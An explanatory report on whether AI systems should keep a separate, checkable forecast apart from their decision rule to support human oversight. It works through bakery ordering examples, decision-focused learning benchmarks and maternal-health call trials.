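# Keeping Prediction Separate from Decision for Human Oversight of AI Systems

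## How prediction and decision can be joined, and what a separate forecast lets an overseer do

An AI system that acts under uncertainty has to estimate something not yet known and choose an action. For example, a bank's system estimates whether an applicant will repay, then grants or refuses the loan. Engineers can build a separate predictor and decision rule, or they can train one model to go straight from the data to a good action. Training a single model this way can produce better actions, but it can also leave its overseers without a prediction they can check.

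A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, before the decision that uses it. A decision rule turns a forecast, a goal and a set of constraints into an action. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) separate prediction from decision for loans. The prediction model supplies the probability of repayment, and the bank considers the interest rate and its business strategy only when making the decision. They add that, in practice, different people, departments or even companies often do the two jobs.

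*Data-driven Decision Support for perishable Goods* (Huber, 2019) describes bakeries where the store manager usually sets the order, often from experience, and loses customers by ordering too little or throws bread away by ordering too much. Suppose a system takes over the ordering. It forecasts sales of 100 loaves for tomorrow and orders 120. The manager knows that road works will halve tomorrow's trade, but the system has no data about them.

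The shop orders 120 loaves when the forecast is 100 because it loses about three times as much on each loaf it is short as on each loaf it throws away. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (Wick, Kerzel and colleagues, 2020) sets out the textbook rule for choosing the order. Let b be the profit lost on each loaf the shop is short, and h the money lost on each loaf left over. The best order is the quantity that demand has probability b/(b+h) of not exceeding. One bread in a German bakery data set sells for €2.45 and costs €0.60, with nothing recovered on leftovers, so b is €1.85, h is €0.60 and b/(b+h) is about 0.755. If the full forecast is a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 29, the best order is about 120 loaves.

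### Three designs

In separate training, engineers fit the predictor only to past outcomes, usually by minimising the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Then they pass its forecasts to a decision rule, often an optimisation program. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) stress in their survey, *Decision-Focused Learning*, that the predictor's training ignores the decision problem that follows. The bakery's predictor would learn from sales records, weather and the calendar, and only the decision rule would use the cost of a wasted loaf.

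The bakery earns its living from orders, though, and a more accurate forecast does not always produce a better one. Researchers therefore measure the decision too, by its regret: how much worse it turns out than the best decision available with the true values known. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the formula for problems in which total cost is a sum of unit costs. Write c for the list of true costs, ĉ for the forecast of that list, and w\*(ĉ) for the action that would be cheapest if the forecast were right. Then

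$$\text{Regret} = c^{\top} w^{*}(\hat{c}) - c^{\top} w^{*}(c)$$

The first term is the true cost of the action chosen from the forecast, and the second is the true cost of the best action. Suppose the bakery's van can use either of two roads, which will actually take 20 and 22 minutes. If the forecast is 40 and 60 minutes, it is badly wrong about both, but the van still takes the faster road, so regret is zero. If the forecast is 22 and 21 minutes, it is off by only two minutes and one minute, but the van takes the slower road, so regret is two minutes.

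Decision training tries to reduce regret directly. The predictor still produces a forecast for the decision rule to act on, but the cost of the resulting action now drives the predictor's training. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) proposes a method that uses the ordinary forecast-error signal but filters out errors that cannot affect the decision. Decision training looks most attractive when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent the true process. Liu also gives an example of this with two roads. One road has a fixed cost, while the other's cost varies with conditions such as weather, and the model has to approximate the varying cost with a straight line. Using the line with the best overall fit, the decision rule switches roads at about 4 on the scale of conditions, when it should switch at about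 1. A line with a visibly worse fit leads it to switch at the right place and make nearly the best choice throughout.

The drawback is that the model's output may no longer be a forecast. Multiplying the van's two travel times by ten doesn't change which road is faster, so forecasts of 20 and 22 minutes, 2 and 2.2, or 200 and 220 all have the same regret. Training on regret alone therefore doesn't favor the pair that matches the actual travel times. *DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in practice, with plots of several methods' predictions on a standard shortest-path problem. The separately trained model's predictions had much the same distribution as the true costs, while those of three decision-training methods were far from it.

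A subtler version could arise in the bakery. Suppose its rule always orders 20% more than the forecast, and on Saturdays, when 100 loaves sell on average, the most profitable order is 132. Decision training will push the Saturday forecast up to 110, because 110 times 1.2 is 132. The order is right, but the forecast now compensates for a flaw in the rule, so anyone who later fixes the rule will get the wrong order. A diagram of this system would show prediction and decision as separate boxes, but separation depends on the objective behind each part, and here both parts serve the same one.

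Yang and colleagues start from an existing predictor and let decision training change each of its outputs by no more than a fixed percentage. A limit of zero keeps the original forecast, and removing the limit gives full decision training. At 10%, the bakery's forecast of 100 could end up between 90 and 110. The limit bounds the distortion but doesn't remove it, and someone has to choose the percentage.

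A single policy maps observations straight to actions without a separate forecast. It can learn by imitating good past decisions or by reinforcement learning, which Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes as learning from data or from interaction when nobody can write down how the environment responds to an action. In *Data-driven inventory management under customer substitution* (2025), Müller, Huber and colleagues trained a neural network to maximize profit for bakeries. The network takes weather, calendar, store and past-sales data and outputs order quantities for six products, without producing a forecast of customer demand.

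### What a forecast of 100 is good for

An overseer is the person or body that checks a system's forecasts or decisions and can change them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into monitoring and intervening, and lists what each requires. To monitor, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and an action that is feasible in the time they have. An oversight affordance is a design feature that lets a person inspect, correct or stop the system. An off switch is an oversight affordance, and so is a visible forecast if it really is a forecast.

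A separate forecast can only meet part of what effective oversight requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Showing the overseer a forecast helps with epistemic access, and letting them edit it adds some causal power. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on the person and the job.

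In the bakery, the manager can first compare the forecast with actual sales. One day proves little, since sales of 80 are well within one standard deviation (29) of the forecast. Over several months, she can check whether demand was below the forecast's median on about half the days and below its 75% mark on about three quarters of them. Forecasts that pass this test are called calibrated. Wick and colleagues test forecasts this way because each combination of product, shop and day yields only one outcome. They find where each day's sales fell within that day's forecast distribution, then check whether those positions are evenly spread. If too many fall near both ends, for instance, the forecasts were too narrow.

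When the shop sells out, its sales records show only how much bread it had, and demand could have been far higher. In hourly data from nine stores over 987 days, Müller and colleagues found stock-outs in roughly 24% of sales hours for buns and 28% for breads. They had to estimate the missing demand from the usual pattern of sales during the day. So even a forecast kept separate from the ordering decision is scored partly on data that earlier orders have distorted.

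Scantamburlo (2024), summarising the loan paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, makes a stronger claim for scoring forecasts, which is that predictions can be checked against a ground truth and decisions cannot. This is slightly too strong for a bakery, where anyone can calculate the regret of an order once demand is known. But somebody must first decide how bad it is to disappoint a customer. For bread, that is a bookkeeping matter. For loans or hospital beds, it may be what people disagree about, so a forecast they can check without first settling that disagreement is much more useful.

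The road works call for the second use, correcting the forecast with outside knowledge. The manager changes the forecast from 100 to 50, and the rule recalculates the order. The new order is 60 if the uncertainty shrinks in proportion and 70 if it stays at 29 loaves, so she also has to estimate the spread. Either way, she adds what she knows without changing the trade-off between waste and empty shelves. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an OTexts forecasting textbook, treats knowledge of coming events as part of the forecast and separates the forecast from goals, which are what one would like to happen. A manager who simply wants less waste should change the rule, because lowering the forecast would spoil the record she would later use to score it.

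A forecast can also be reused when goals or constraints change. If a café agrees to take leftover loaves at €0.40 each, the loss on an unsold loaf drops from €0.60 to €0.20, the ratio rises to about 0.90, and the same forecast now justifies an order of 138. If an oven fails and the bakery can make only 90, the order is 90. Neither change requires retraining the forecasting model. Wick and colleagues considered learning the order quantity directly and argued against it largely on these grounds. With a separate demand forecast, a retailer can simulate how waste and stock-outs trade off, share the forecast with suppliers, or study what a promotion did to demand. Most of them worked for Blue Yonder, which sells forecasting software, and they acknowledge that a separate demand model lets a vendor carry improvements from one retail chain to another. Their argument holds without that commercial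 interest, but it supports forecasting the whole distribution, because the bakery could not have worked out 138 from the number 100 alone.

The last use of a separate forecast is to find the source of a fault. Suppose that, for a month, the system orders 120 loaves a day, the shop sells 80 and 40 go in the bin. If the forecast was 100, the predictor is forecasting too high, and someone should look at its data. If the forecast was 80, the predictor is fine and the rule is adding far too many extra loaves, perhaps because somebody entered the wrong cost for a wasted loaf. Orders, sales and waste are the same in both cases, so an overseer needs the forecast to tell them apart. Where one firm supplies the predictor and another sets the rule, the overseer also needs it to know which firm has to make the repair.

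### What is left when only the order is visible

If the forecast of 100 is hidden, the manager sees only an order of 120. She can still overrule the order or switch the system off. She can also record waste and sell-outs, and replace the system if a rival does better. If the system accepts changes to its inputs, she can tell it that tomorrow is a public holiday and see what happens to the order.

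The road works are harder to adjust for. She might halve the order to 60, which is one of the two answers she would have reached from the forecast. But she cannot tell whether the system already had the road works in its data. If it did, 120 may be a cut from a usual 240, and halving it again would leave the shelves bare by noon. She also cannot tell whether 120 includes a cushion or is just the smallest batch the supplier will deliver. An off switch doesn't help with any of this. She would have to build her own forecast, which is the work the system was meant to take over.

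In the simplest settings, the manager can recover a forecast from an order, which weakens the case for separation. If she knows the two losses and trusts the system to balance them correctly, an order of 120 amounts to a forecast that demand will stay within 120 on about three days in four. She can score that forecast against the till records. But it gives her only one point on the curve, and her inference depends on the rule she may want to check. Recovering a forecast is also much harder when products interact. In Müller and colleagues' data, an estimated 43% to 75% of customers would take another product when their first choice had gone, so the right order for each loaf depends on the orders for all the others, and no single order quantity can be converted back into a forecast of demand.

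The value of a separate forecast depends on how much performance is lost by using one, and the bakery data give a first indication. Müller and colleagues compared their single network with a pipeline in which a similar network forecast demand and an optimiser then set the orders. The single network did better on buns and about 1% worse on breads. An earlier study of a German bakery chain by Huber, Müller and colleagues, *A data-driven newsvendor problem*, found that better forecasting was the largest source of benefit in its data-driven methods.

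Separation did much worse in one of Müller and colleagues' artificial tests, where profit fell as much as eight percentage points short of the best attainable. Demand in that test was far more uncertain on some kinds of day than on others, but the pipeline pooled all its past errors as if every day were equally uncertain. Some of the loss therefore came from a crude forecast, and a separate predictor of the full distribution might avoid it. Evidence is still needed on how much separation reduces performance when the forecasts are as good as they can reasonably be, and on how much of the scoring, correction, reuse and diagnosis overseers actually get from it.

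## Benchmark comparisons of separate training and decision training

To estimate how much separation worsens decisions, benchmark studies apply separate training and decision training to the same data and compare the results. Separate training produces worse decisions by the largest margin when the predictor is too simple for the data. The margin is small when the forecasts are already good, and separate training sometimes produces better decisions when the decision problem changes after training.

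### How decision training works

In the van example, the true times are 20 and 22 minutes, and the forecast is 22 and 21. In each round of decision training, an optimization program, or solver, finds the best action for the forecast, which here is the second road. The training program then uses the recorded true times to compute the regret, which is two minutes, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that should reduce that regret.

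The nudge needs a gradient, which states how fast the regret changes as each parameter changes. Write θ for the parameters, ĉ for the forecast and w\* for the action. The chain rule of calculus splits the gradient into three factors:

$$\frac{d\,\text{Regret}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial\,\text{Regret}}{\partial w^{*}} \cdot \frac{\partial w^{*}}{\partial \hat{c}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{c}}{\partial \theta}$$

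The middle factor causes the trouble. If the first road's forecast drops from 22 to 21.5 minutes, the van still takes the second road and the regret is still two minutes. The van switches only when the forecast falls below 21, and the regret then drops to zero. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) explains that regret for discrete choices is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't show which way to move the forecast.

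A common way round this is to train on a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that stands in for regret. The standard one is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022) for problems where total cost is a sum of unit costs:

$$L_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = -\min_{w}\,(2\hat{c} - c)^{\top} w \;+\; 2\hat{c}^{\top} w^{*}(c) \;-\; c^{\top} w^{*}(c)$$

The minimum runs over all permitted actions. SPO+ is never smaller than the regret, and it is convex, so any local minimum of the loss itself is also a global minimum. For the forecast of 22 and 21 minutes, 2ĉ − c is 24 and 20, and the loss is −20 + 44 − 20 = 4. Lowering the first forecast to 21.5 cuts the loss to 3 but leaves the regret unchanged, so SPO+ gives training a slope to follow where the regret is flat.

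However, SPO+ does not restore the forecast's meaning. In this example, the loss is zero whenever the first road's forecast is at least a minute below the second's, so a forecast of 40 and 60 minutes gets a perfect score.

Differentiable solvers still train on the regret but make the middle factor usable. They suit problems whose best action shifts smoothly with the forecast, such as dividing money among stocks, because the conditions that define the best action also determine how fast it shifts. For an all-or-nothing choice, researchers add a small quadratic penalty during training. The solver then splits the van between the two roads when their forecasts are close, and the split changes smoothly with the forecasts.

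Random perturbation has a similar effect and works with an ordinary solver. The training program adds random noise to the forecast many times, solves each noisy version and averages the actions. If the van takes the first road in 30% of the draws when that road's forecast is 22 minutes, it will take that road slightly more often when the forecast is 21.9 minutes.

Decision training takes extra computing time because it calls the solver while the predictor is learning, which separate training never does. SPO+ calls the solver for every training case on every pass through the data, and a differentiable solver must also compute how each solution would shift if the predictions changed. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues reduce this time by solving only occasionally and reusing the last solution's "shadow prices", the value of one more unit of each scarce resource. On their larger tasks, a differentiable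 solver eventually reached slightly lower regret than their method but took roughly a hundred times as long.

### Routes, knapsacks and portfolios

Lee, Jin and Lee's *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* reports one of the more informative comparisons. Their method, PEAR, filters out forecast errors that cannot affect the decision. In the route task, the system must find the cheapest path across a 5 by 5 grid with 40 road segments. In the knapsack task, it must choose the most valuable set from 100 items without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers trained each method on 1,000 cases, validated it on another 500 and tested it on a further 500, repeating every run with five random seeds.

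The predictor was always linear, but the researchers generated the true costs by raising a weighted sum of the input data to the power of 2, 4, 6 or 8. At the highest power, the predictor was fitting a straight line to a steep curve. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best attainable total, along with the mean squared error of the forecasts.

| Task | Training | Regret, power 2 | Regret, power 4 | Regret, power 6 | Regret, power 8 | Forecast error, power 2 | Forecast error, power 8 |
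|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | Separate | 0.135% | 1.967% | 6.561% | 15.428% | 0.00 | 4.59 |
| Routes | SPO+ | 0.120% | 0.761% | 2.281% | 4.403% | 0.31 | 6.24 |
| Routes | PEAR | 0.104% | 0.774% | 2.138% | 4.246% | 0.01 | 5.23 |
| Knapsack | Separate | 0.351% | 0.922% | 1.717% | 2.285% | 0.18 | 139.42 |
| Knapsack | SPO+ | 0.291% | 0.381% | 0.608% | 0.763% | 4.59 | 141.33 |
| Knapsack | PEAR | 0.287% | 0.315% | 0.388% | 0.437% | 2.54 | 187.62 |

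At power 2, separate training produced almost perfect route forecasts. SPO+ lowered regret by 0.015 percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs, and made the forecasts noticeably worse. On the knapsack, it lowered regret by 0.06 points but multiplied the forecast error by about 25. An overseer who wanted to check or reuse the forecasts would have little reason to choose SPO+ for such small gains.

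At power 8, by contrast, SPO+ cut route regret by more than two thirds while raising forecast error by about a third. On the knapsack, it also cut regret by two thirds but raised forecast error by only about 1%. The separately trained forecasts were already poor, so decision training had less accuracy to lose.

These results mostly measure what happens when a predictor is misspecified. They provide little evidence about predictors that can represent the true process, for which decision training can even be a disadvantage. Liu points out that turning a forecast into an action and then into a cost discards much of the information in the data, so a well-specified model can learn more slowly from decision costs than from outcomes.

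Noise also narrows the gap, because neither kind of training can predict the random part of the costs. When the researchers multiplied the power-8 costs by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, route regret rose to 20.7% under separate training and 10.5% under SPO+. Regret under separate training was then about twice that under SPO+, compared with three and a half times without noise.

Regret also depends on the decision-training method. One perturbation method had a route regret of 14.8% at power 8, hardly better than separate training. Lee, Jin and Lee also tested the methods on 372 real properties, where the task is to pick building investments from predicted sale prices. Separate training had a regret of 1.22%, against 0.72% for SPO+ and 0.51% for PEAR. It beat two of the other decision-training methods, one of which had a regret of 12.2%. The variation between runs was nearly as large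 as the averages.

The portfolio test used a forecasting model to predict the returns of large American companies 21 trading days ahead, with data from 2010 to 2024. Regret was 90.8% under separate training and 85.4% under PEAR, and two differentiable solvers fell in between. PEAR's annual return was 58.8%, compared with 37.5% for separate training, although its forecast error was about a third higher. These returns come from a single test period at the end of the data. PEAR's regret also varied by about seven points from run to run, which is more than its 5.4-point lead. Every method's regret was high, so all of them did far worse than the portfolio that perfect foresight would have chosen.

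### When the constraints change after training

In the bakery example, the manager could keep using the same forecast when a failed oven or a new buyer for leftovers changed the decision problem. Lee, Jin and Lee tested a similar case by training each model on one version of a problem, then changing the constraints and measuring regret without retraining.

For routes, the models were trained on trips from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner, then tested on trips between the other two corners. The rule that generated the road costs stayed the same. At power 8, separate training had a regret of 14.0% on the new trips, about the same as before. SPO+'s regret rose from 4.4% to 43.4%, and PEAR's from 4.2% to 21.4%. At power 2, where SPO+ had a tiny advantage on the original trips, its regret rose from 0.12% to 9.4%, while separate training stayed at 0.14%.

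For example, suppose a model overstates the travel time on every road into a junction by five minutes and understates it on every road out by five. These errors cancel on every route through the junction, so training on regret never corrects them. On the new trips, traffic uses the north–south roads in the opposite direction. Some routes now enter and leave the junction by roads with overstated times, so their predicted totals are ten minutes too high.

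The methods ranked in the same order on portfolios. The researchers trained the models on portfolios that could only hold stocks, then allowed bets on falling prices. With the loosest limit on such bets, separate training had the lowest regret at 138%, compared with 153% for PEAR and over 160% for the differentiable solvers, but none of these portfolios was good.

On the knapsack problem, by contrast, decision training did better than separate training when the weight limit got tighter. The models had trained with a limit of half the items' total weight. When the limit fell to 30%, regret at power 8 was 4.3% under separate training, 2.0% under SPO+ and 1.6% under PEAR. Lee, Jin and Lee suggest that solving a knapsack depends on ranking the items correctly, and that decision training learns this ranking, which carries over to a new limit. This explains only part of their data, because when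 the limit rose to 90%, separate training beat SPO+ at every power, though PEAR still did at least as well as separate training.

An overseer therefore cannot assume that a decision-trained forecast will still work when the constraints change, or that it will fail. The outcome depends on whether errors that did not affect decisions in the old problem affect them in the new one. A separately trained forecast is safer to reuse because its training did not depend on the old constraints. But a weak predictor trained this way can still produce worse decisions, as happened with the smaller knapsack.

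### Training for both aims

Some methods try to reduce regret while keeping the forecast accurate. Yang and colleagues do this with their percentage limit on how far decision training may move an existing forecast. They prove that this also limits how much accuracy can fall. If forecasts are typically around 100 and the limit is 10%, the forecasts' root-mean-square error can rise by at most about 10.

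They tested the method with market data from DiDi Chuxing, a ride-hailing company where three of them worked. The task was to divide a subsidy budget among 105 cities, using predictions of how well subsidies would work in each. DiDi's separately trained model had a regret of 2.54% and a squared forecast error of 0.45. A neural network trained with SPO+ reduced regret to 2.40%, but its forecast error was 2.04. Adjusting DiDi's model within a limit reduced regret to 2.39% and kept nearly all of the accuracy, with an error of 0.49. The true rates clustered around two values. The limited method preserved that pattern, while the SPO+ network's predictions had a single peak.

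The limited method gained more when it adjusted DiDi's simulation of the ride-hailing market, cutting regret from 2.79% to 2.11% while raising forecast error by less than 1%. Regret stopped improving once the limit passed about 20%, but forecast error kept growing, so at least in this problem, removing the limit would have made forecasts less accurate without reducing regret further.

Synthetic tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that a better predictor can matter more than the training objective. They compared ordinary training with full decision training for three kinds of model on four data sets. Decision training lowered regret in only six of the twelve comparisons, and never by more than 1.2 percentage points. That largest gain came on a portfolio data set, where the regret of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell from 35.7% to 34.5%. On the same data set, separately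 trained boosted trees, which build each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, had a regret of 16.4%. A team with a weak forecast might therefore do better to replace the predictor before changing the training objective.

In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) use each training update to improve both a model's forecasts and the resulting decisions. They found that the change that would improve the forecasts often points away from the change that would improve the decisions. The forecast change is also typically 10 to 1,000 times larger, so adding the two can leave the decision change with little effect. Their method ignores the difference in size and updates the model in the direction halfway between the two. In a second version, the forecast change has less influence as training goes on.

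Both versions of the combined method did better than separate training or decision training alone on all five tasks. One task was to choose websites for advertisements so that as many users as possible would click at least once. Regret, measured from 0 for the best possible decision to 1 for the worst case, was 0.425 under separate training, 0.163 under decision training and about 0.10 under the combined method. On the portfolio task the three were almost level, at 0.515, 0.517 and 0.504.

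Part of the benefit may come from steadier training. On the simplest knapsack task, separate training had an average regret of 0.258, with a reported spread of 0.318. Giving the decision cost a weight of 1% reduced regret to 0.063 and the spread to 0.040. Jeon and colleagues report only regret, so their results do not show how much forecast accuracy the combined method keeps. They prove that the halfway version settles at a point where no small change would improve both aims at once, but forecasts at such a point can still be poor.

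### Ordering stock that expires

The route and knapsack tasks involve a single decision. Liao, Peng and Rong (2026), in *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge*, studied repeated orders for products such as fresh milk and beer, where today's order affects later waste and shortages. Their real data covered 853 combinations of product and distribution center at a beverage company. They trained on 60 days of data and tested on the next 30. In the basic setup, products lasted seven days, orders went out every four days, and delivery times were uncertain.

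The separately trained system forecast demand and delivery times, then passed the forecasts to an established rule that balances the expected costs of ordering too much and too little. The black-box policy was a neural network that took the data and current stock as input and output an order. Liao and colleagues trained it by assigning to each order the storage, waste and shortage costs that would later result from it.

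A third policy combined learning with a known structure from inventory theory. It forecast demand and delivery time, calculated how much stock would be left when the delivery arrived, and ordered enough to reach a target level that the network had learned. Liao and colleagues trained the whole policy at once, using the cost of the order plus penalties for forecast errors. They also made a boosted version that multiplied the policy's orders by a constant chosen on the training data.

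On the real data, the structured policy usually came first, separate training second and the black box third. Synthetic data from four settings of increasing complexity gave average costs for each:

| Policy | Independent demand, fixed delivery time | Correlated demand, fixed delivery time | Correlated demand, random delivery time | Shared shocks to demand and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 9.317 | 15.987 | 19.480 | 23.607 |
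| Black box | 8.934 | 16.322 | 20.237 | 24.890 |
| Structured | 8.886 | 15.055 | 19.146 | 22.993 |
| Structured, boosted | 8.814 | 14.834 | 18.539 | 22.234 |

The black box beat separate training only in the simplest setting. The structured policy cost about 2% to 6% less than separate training, but the difference was not statistically significant in the two settings with random delivery times. The boosted version's advantage over separate training was significant in all four settings.

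These figures do not isolate the effect of training the parts together, because the structured policy and the separate system also used different ordering rules. Liao and colleagues did not test separately trained forecasts with the structured policy's rule, so the rule may account for some of the structured policy's lead. The choice of rule may also explain why separate training beat every other policy on the real data when products lasted only four days, since the balancing rule has its strongest performance guarantees for products with short lives.

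The black box's more basic problem was that it had too little data to learn from. Inventory theory implies that a shop holding fresher stock should order no more than one holding the same amount of older stock, because less of the fresher stock will expire. In the simpler settings, the black box sometimes ordered more when the same amount of stock was fresher, and in the complex ones its orders barely responded to the stock on hand. The structured policy followed the theory because its calculation of leftover stock already included the rules for how stock ages and is sold.

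The structured policy also gives an overseer more scope to change an order by correcting a forecast, though this scope is limited. The black box produces demand and delivery forecasts too, because predicting them helped its training, but its order does not depend on those outputs. If a manager adjusted the displayed demand forecast to account for road works, the order would stay the same. In the structured policy, the same correction would change the estimate of leftover stock and therefore the order, but it would only account for sales before the delivery arrives. Expected sales after that are built into the learned target, which the manager would have to adjust separately.

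No benchmark here includes a manager who could make such a correction, and most use synthetic data and simple predictors. Suppose a separately trained system costs 3% more on an ordinary day, but correcting its forecast halves the cost of a day with road works. If the rival system allows no correction and the two would otherwise cost the same on such days, the separate system is cheaper overall when road works occur on more than about one day in 18. Benchmarks can help estimate the 3%, but the value of the correction depends on what the manager knows and whether she uses it well, and these experiments measured neither.

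## Field trials and deployed systems trained on decisions

A field trial measures what happens when a system makes real decisions, whereas a benchmark scores it on stored data. The fullest series of trials comes from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends weekly recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of the mothers drop out within three months. A personal call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but the staff can make only a few hundred calls a week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that chose whom to call. SAHELI went into use in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers.

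### How SAHELI chose whom to call

SAHELI counts a mother as listening in a given week if she plays at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A neural network uses her registration details, such as age, income, education and stage of pregnancy, to predict four probabilities that she will listen the following week, one for each combination of whether she is listening now and whether she gets a call.

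A decision rule turns these probabilities into a score called the Whittle index. Imagine that the charity earns a bonus, measured in weeks of listening, for leaving a mother alone this week. The index is the smallest bonus that would make leaving her alone as good as calling her, so a high index means that a call would do a lot of good. The formula is short for a mother who has stopped listening, if calls make no difference to mothers who are already listening and future weeks count as much as this one. Write p for her chance of resuming without a call, q for her chance of resuming with one, and r for her chance of continuing once she has resumed:

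$$\text{Index} = \frac{q - p}{1 - (r - p)}$$

If a call would raise a mother's chance of resuming from 10% to 50%, and she would then have a 90% chance of continuing each week, her index is 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the call is worth two extra weeks of listening. If her chance of continuing were only 30%, the call would be worth half a week. A mother with a 60% chance of resuming without a call and 70% with one has an index of only about 0.14, even with the same 90% chance of continuing. Each week, SAHELI puts the mothers with the highest indices on the call list.

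The researchers trained this network in both ways. Separate training fits the four probabilities to recorded changes in listening. Decision training adjusts the same network to increase the listening that its call lists would have produced, as estimated from past records. Both methods rely on data that contain little evidence about the effect of a call. In the data for the main trial, which covered 19,944 mothers over five weeks, only 3% of the recorded week-to-week changes followed a call.

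Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, first compared the two methods on the charity's past records. They divided mothers into groups of 639 and allowed each group 18 calls a week for seven weeks, or 126 in total. Separate training had the lower prediction error, but its calls would have led to only about 15 extra messages heard across a group, no better than calling mothers at random. Decision training's calls would have led to about 50. These estimates favor decision training because they use the measure it was trying to maximize, but it also did better in a simulator built from the data.

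### The trial with 9,000 mothers

Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, then compared the two methods in a field trial. They divided 9,000 mothers into three equal groups with similar backgrounds and listening habits. One group received no personal calls. In each of the other two, health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks. The list of mothers to call came from separate training in one group and from decision training in the other. All the mothers continued to receive the recorded messages, and the researchers tracked their listening for four weeks after the calls ended.

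For each week, the researchers counted how far the number of listeners had fallen since the start, then added up these drops. The total for the group without calls was 1,765. Decision training reduced this total by 560, or 31%, and separate training reduced it by 181, or 10%. With 1,800 calls under each method, that is a reduction of one for about every three calls with decision training and one for about every ten with separate training.

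The difference between decision training and no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.024), while the difference between separate training and no calls was not (p = 0.48). This doesn't establish that decision training beat separate training, because the reported effects and p-values imply a gap between the two of only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could plausibly explain. The paper also has an erratum to its significance analysis, which is another reason not to rely on the exact p-values.

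The researchers did find a significant difference between the lists on another measure. Mothers on the decision-trained list listened to 17 seconds more of each message in the two weeks after a call than in the two weeks before, compared with 7 seconds more for mothers on the other list. But the lists contained different mothers, and a list with more mothers at a low point in their listening will show a larger rebound even if its calls are no more effective.

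After the trial, the researchers estimated each mother's true probabilities from her behavior and compared them with the forecasts. The average error across all mothers was 0.31 under decision training and 0.25 under separate training. For the mothers who most deserved a call, decision training had the lower error, at 0.35 against 0.37. Its list included 41% of those mothers, compared with 22% for separate training. The scores from decision training also fell into two clusters, while those from separate training had a single peak. Verma and colleagues interpret the clusters as a learned boundary between mothers to call and mothers not to call.

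The decision-trained network's four outputs therefore still looked like probabilities, but training had shaped them for choosing which mothers to call. The separately trained forecasts would have been better for predicting how many mothers would be listening next month, though their average error of 0.25 is large for a probability. In simulations with 100 mothers, the advantage of decision training shrank as the training data grew. Training for the wrong number of weekly calls also reduced its performance by up to 6%.

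### Other trials at the same charity

Separate training looked much better in an earlier pilot. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) divided 23,003 mothers into three groups. One received calls guided by a separately trained system, one received calls in order of enrollment, and one received no calls initiated by the charity. Over seven weeks, the separately trained system prevented 622 of 1,944 drops, or 32%. Calling in order of enrollment prevented 101, which was not significantly better than initiating no calls. The separately trained system used about 1,575 calls, or about two and a half per drop prevented, which was slightly better per call than decision training did in the later trial.

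The pilot used a different predictor, which grouped mothers with similar listening patterns into 40 clusters and gave every mother in a cluster the same four probabilities. This pooling may have helped with the shortage of data on calls, but the pilot also differed in its year, its cohort and the share of mothers who received calls. Two further trials of separate training went badly.

| Trial | Training | Mothers in the trial | Calls per week in each called group | Drops prevented, relative to no calls |
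|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Separate | 23,003 | About 225 | 32% |
| January 2022 | Separate | 44,000 | 250 | Not significant |
| May 2022 | Separate | 15,000 | 175 | Not significant |
| Later in 2022 | Separate | 9,000 | 300 | 10%, not significant |
| Later in 2022 | Decision | 9,000 | 300 | 31% |

The results of separate training vary so much from trial to trial that a single trial of decision training cannot show what advantage decision training usually has. Yet in their list of lessons from the project, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as confirmed that decision quality is superior to predictive accuracy.

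*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) uses the forecasts to investigate the first three trials. The average forecast error was 0.33 in April 2021, 0.40 in January 2022 and 0.30 in May 2022, so one of the failed trials had the lowest error. The paper also measures how far the 200 top-ranked mothers were from their proper places, as a fraction of the whole list. This error was 0.44 in the successful trial and 0.50 and 0.49 in the two that failed. Random selection would score about 0.5, so by this measure the rankings in the failed trials were little or no better than chance.

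Because SAHELI produced probabilities and then a ranking, the researchers could compare each with what happened, as in the bakery example, and see that the fault lay in the ordering at the top of the list. The evidence is thin, since even an irrelevant measure would put three trials in the right order one time in six. The true probabilities were also partly guesswork. More than 80% of the mothers never received a call, so the researchers had to use data from similar mothers who did to estimate how the others would have responded.

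A later study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), looked beyond listening to mothers' health knowledge and habits. It enrolled 34,453 mothers in three cohorts and compared calls chosen by a model trained on decisions with no calls. Some months later, interviewers surveyed the mothers without knowing which group each belonged to. In the first two cohorts, 31% of mothers in the called group were still taking calcium after delivery, compared with 24% of similar mothers without calls. Scores also rose on questions about iron tablets and the baby's birth weight, but the iron result had a p-value of 0.098. The survey had 23 questions, so chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The study had no group whose calls were chosen by a separately trained model, so it cannot show which kind of training leads to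 better health.

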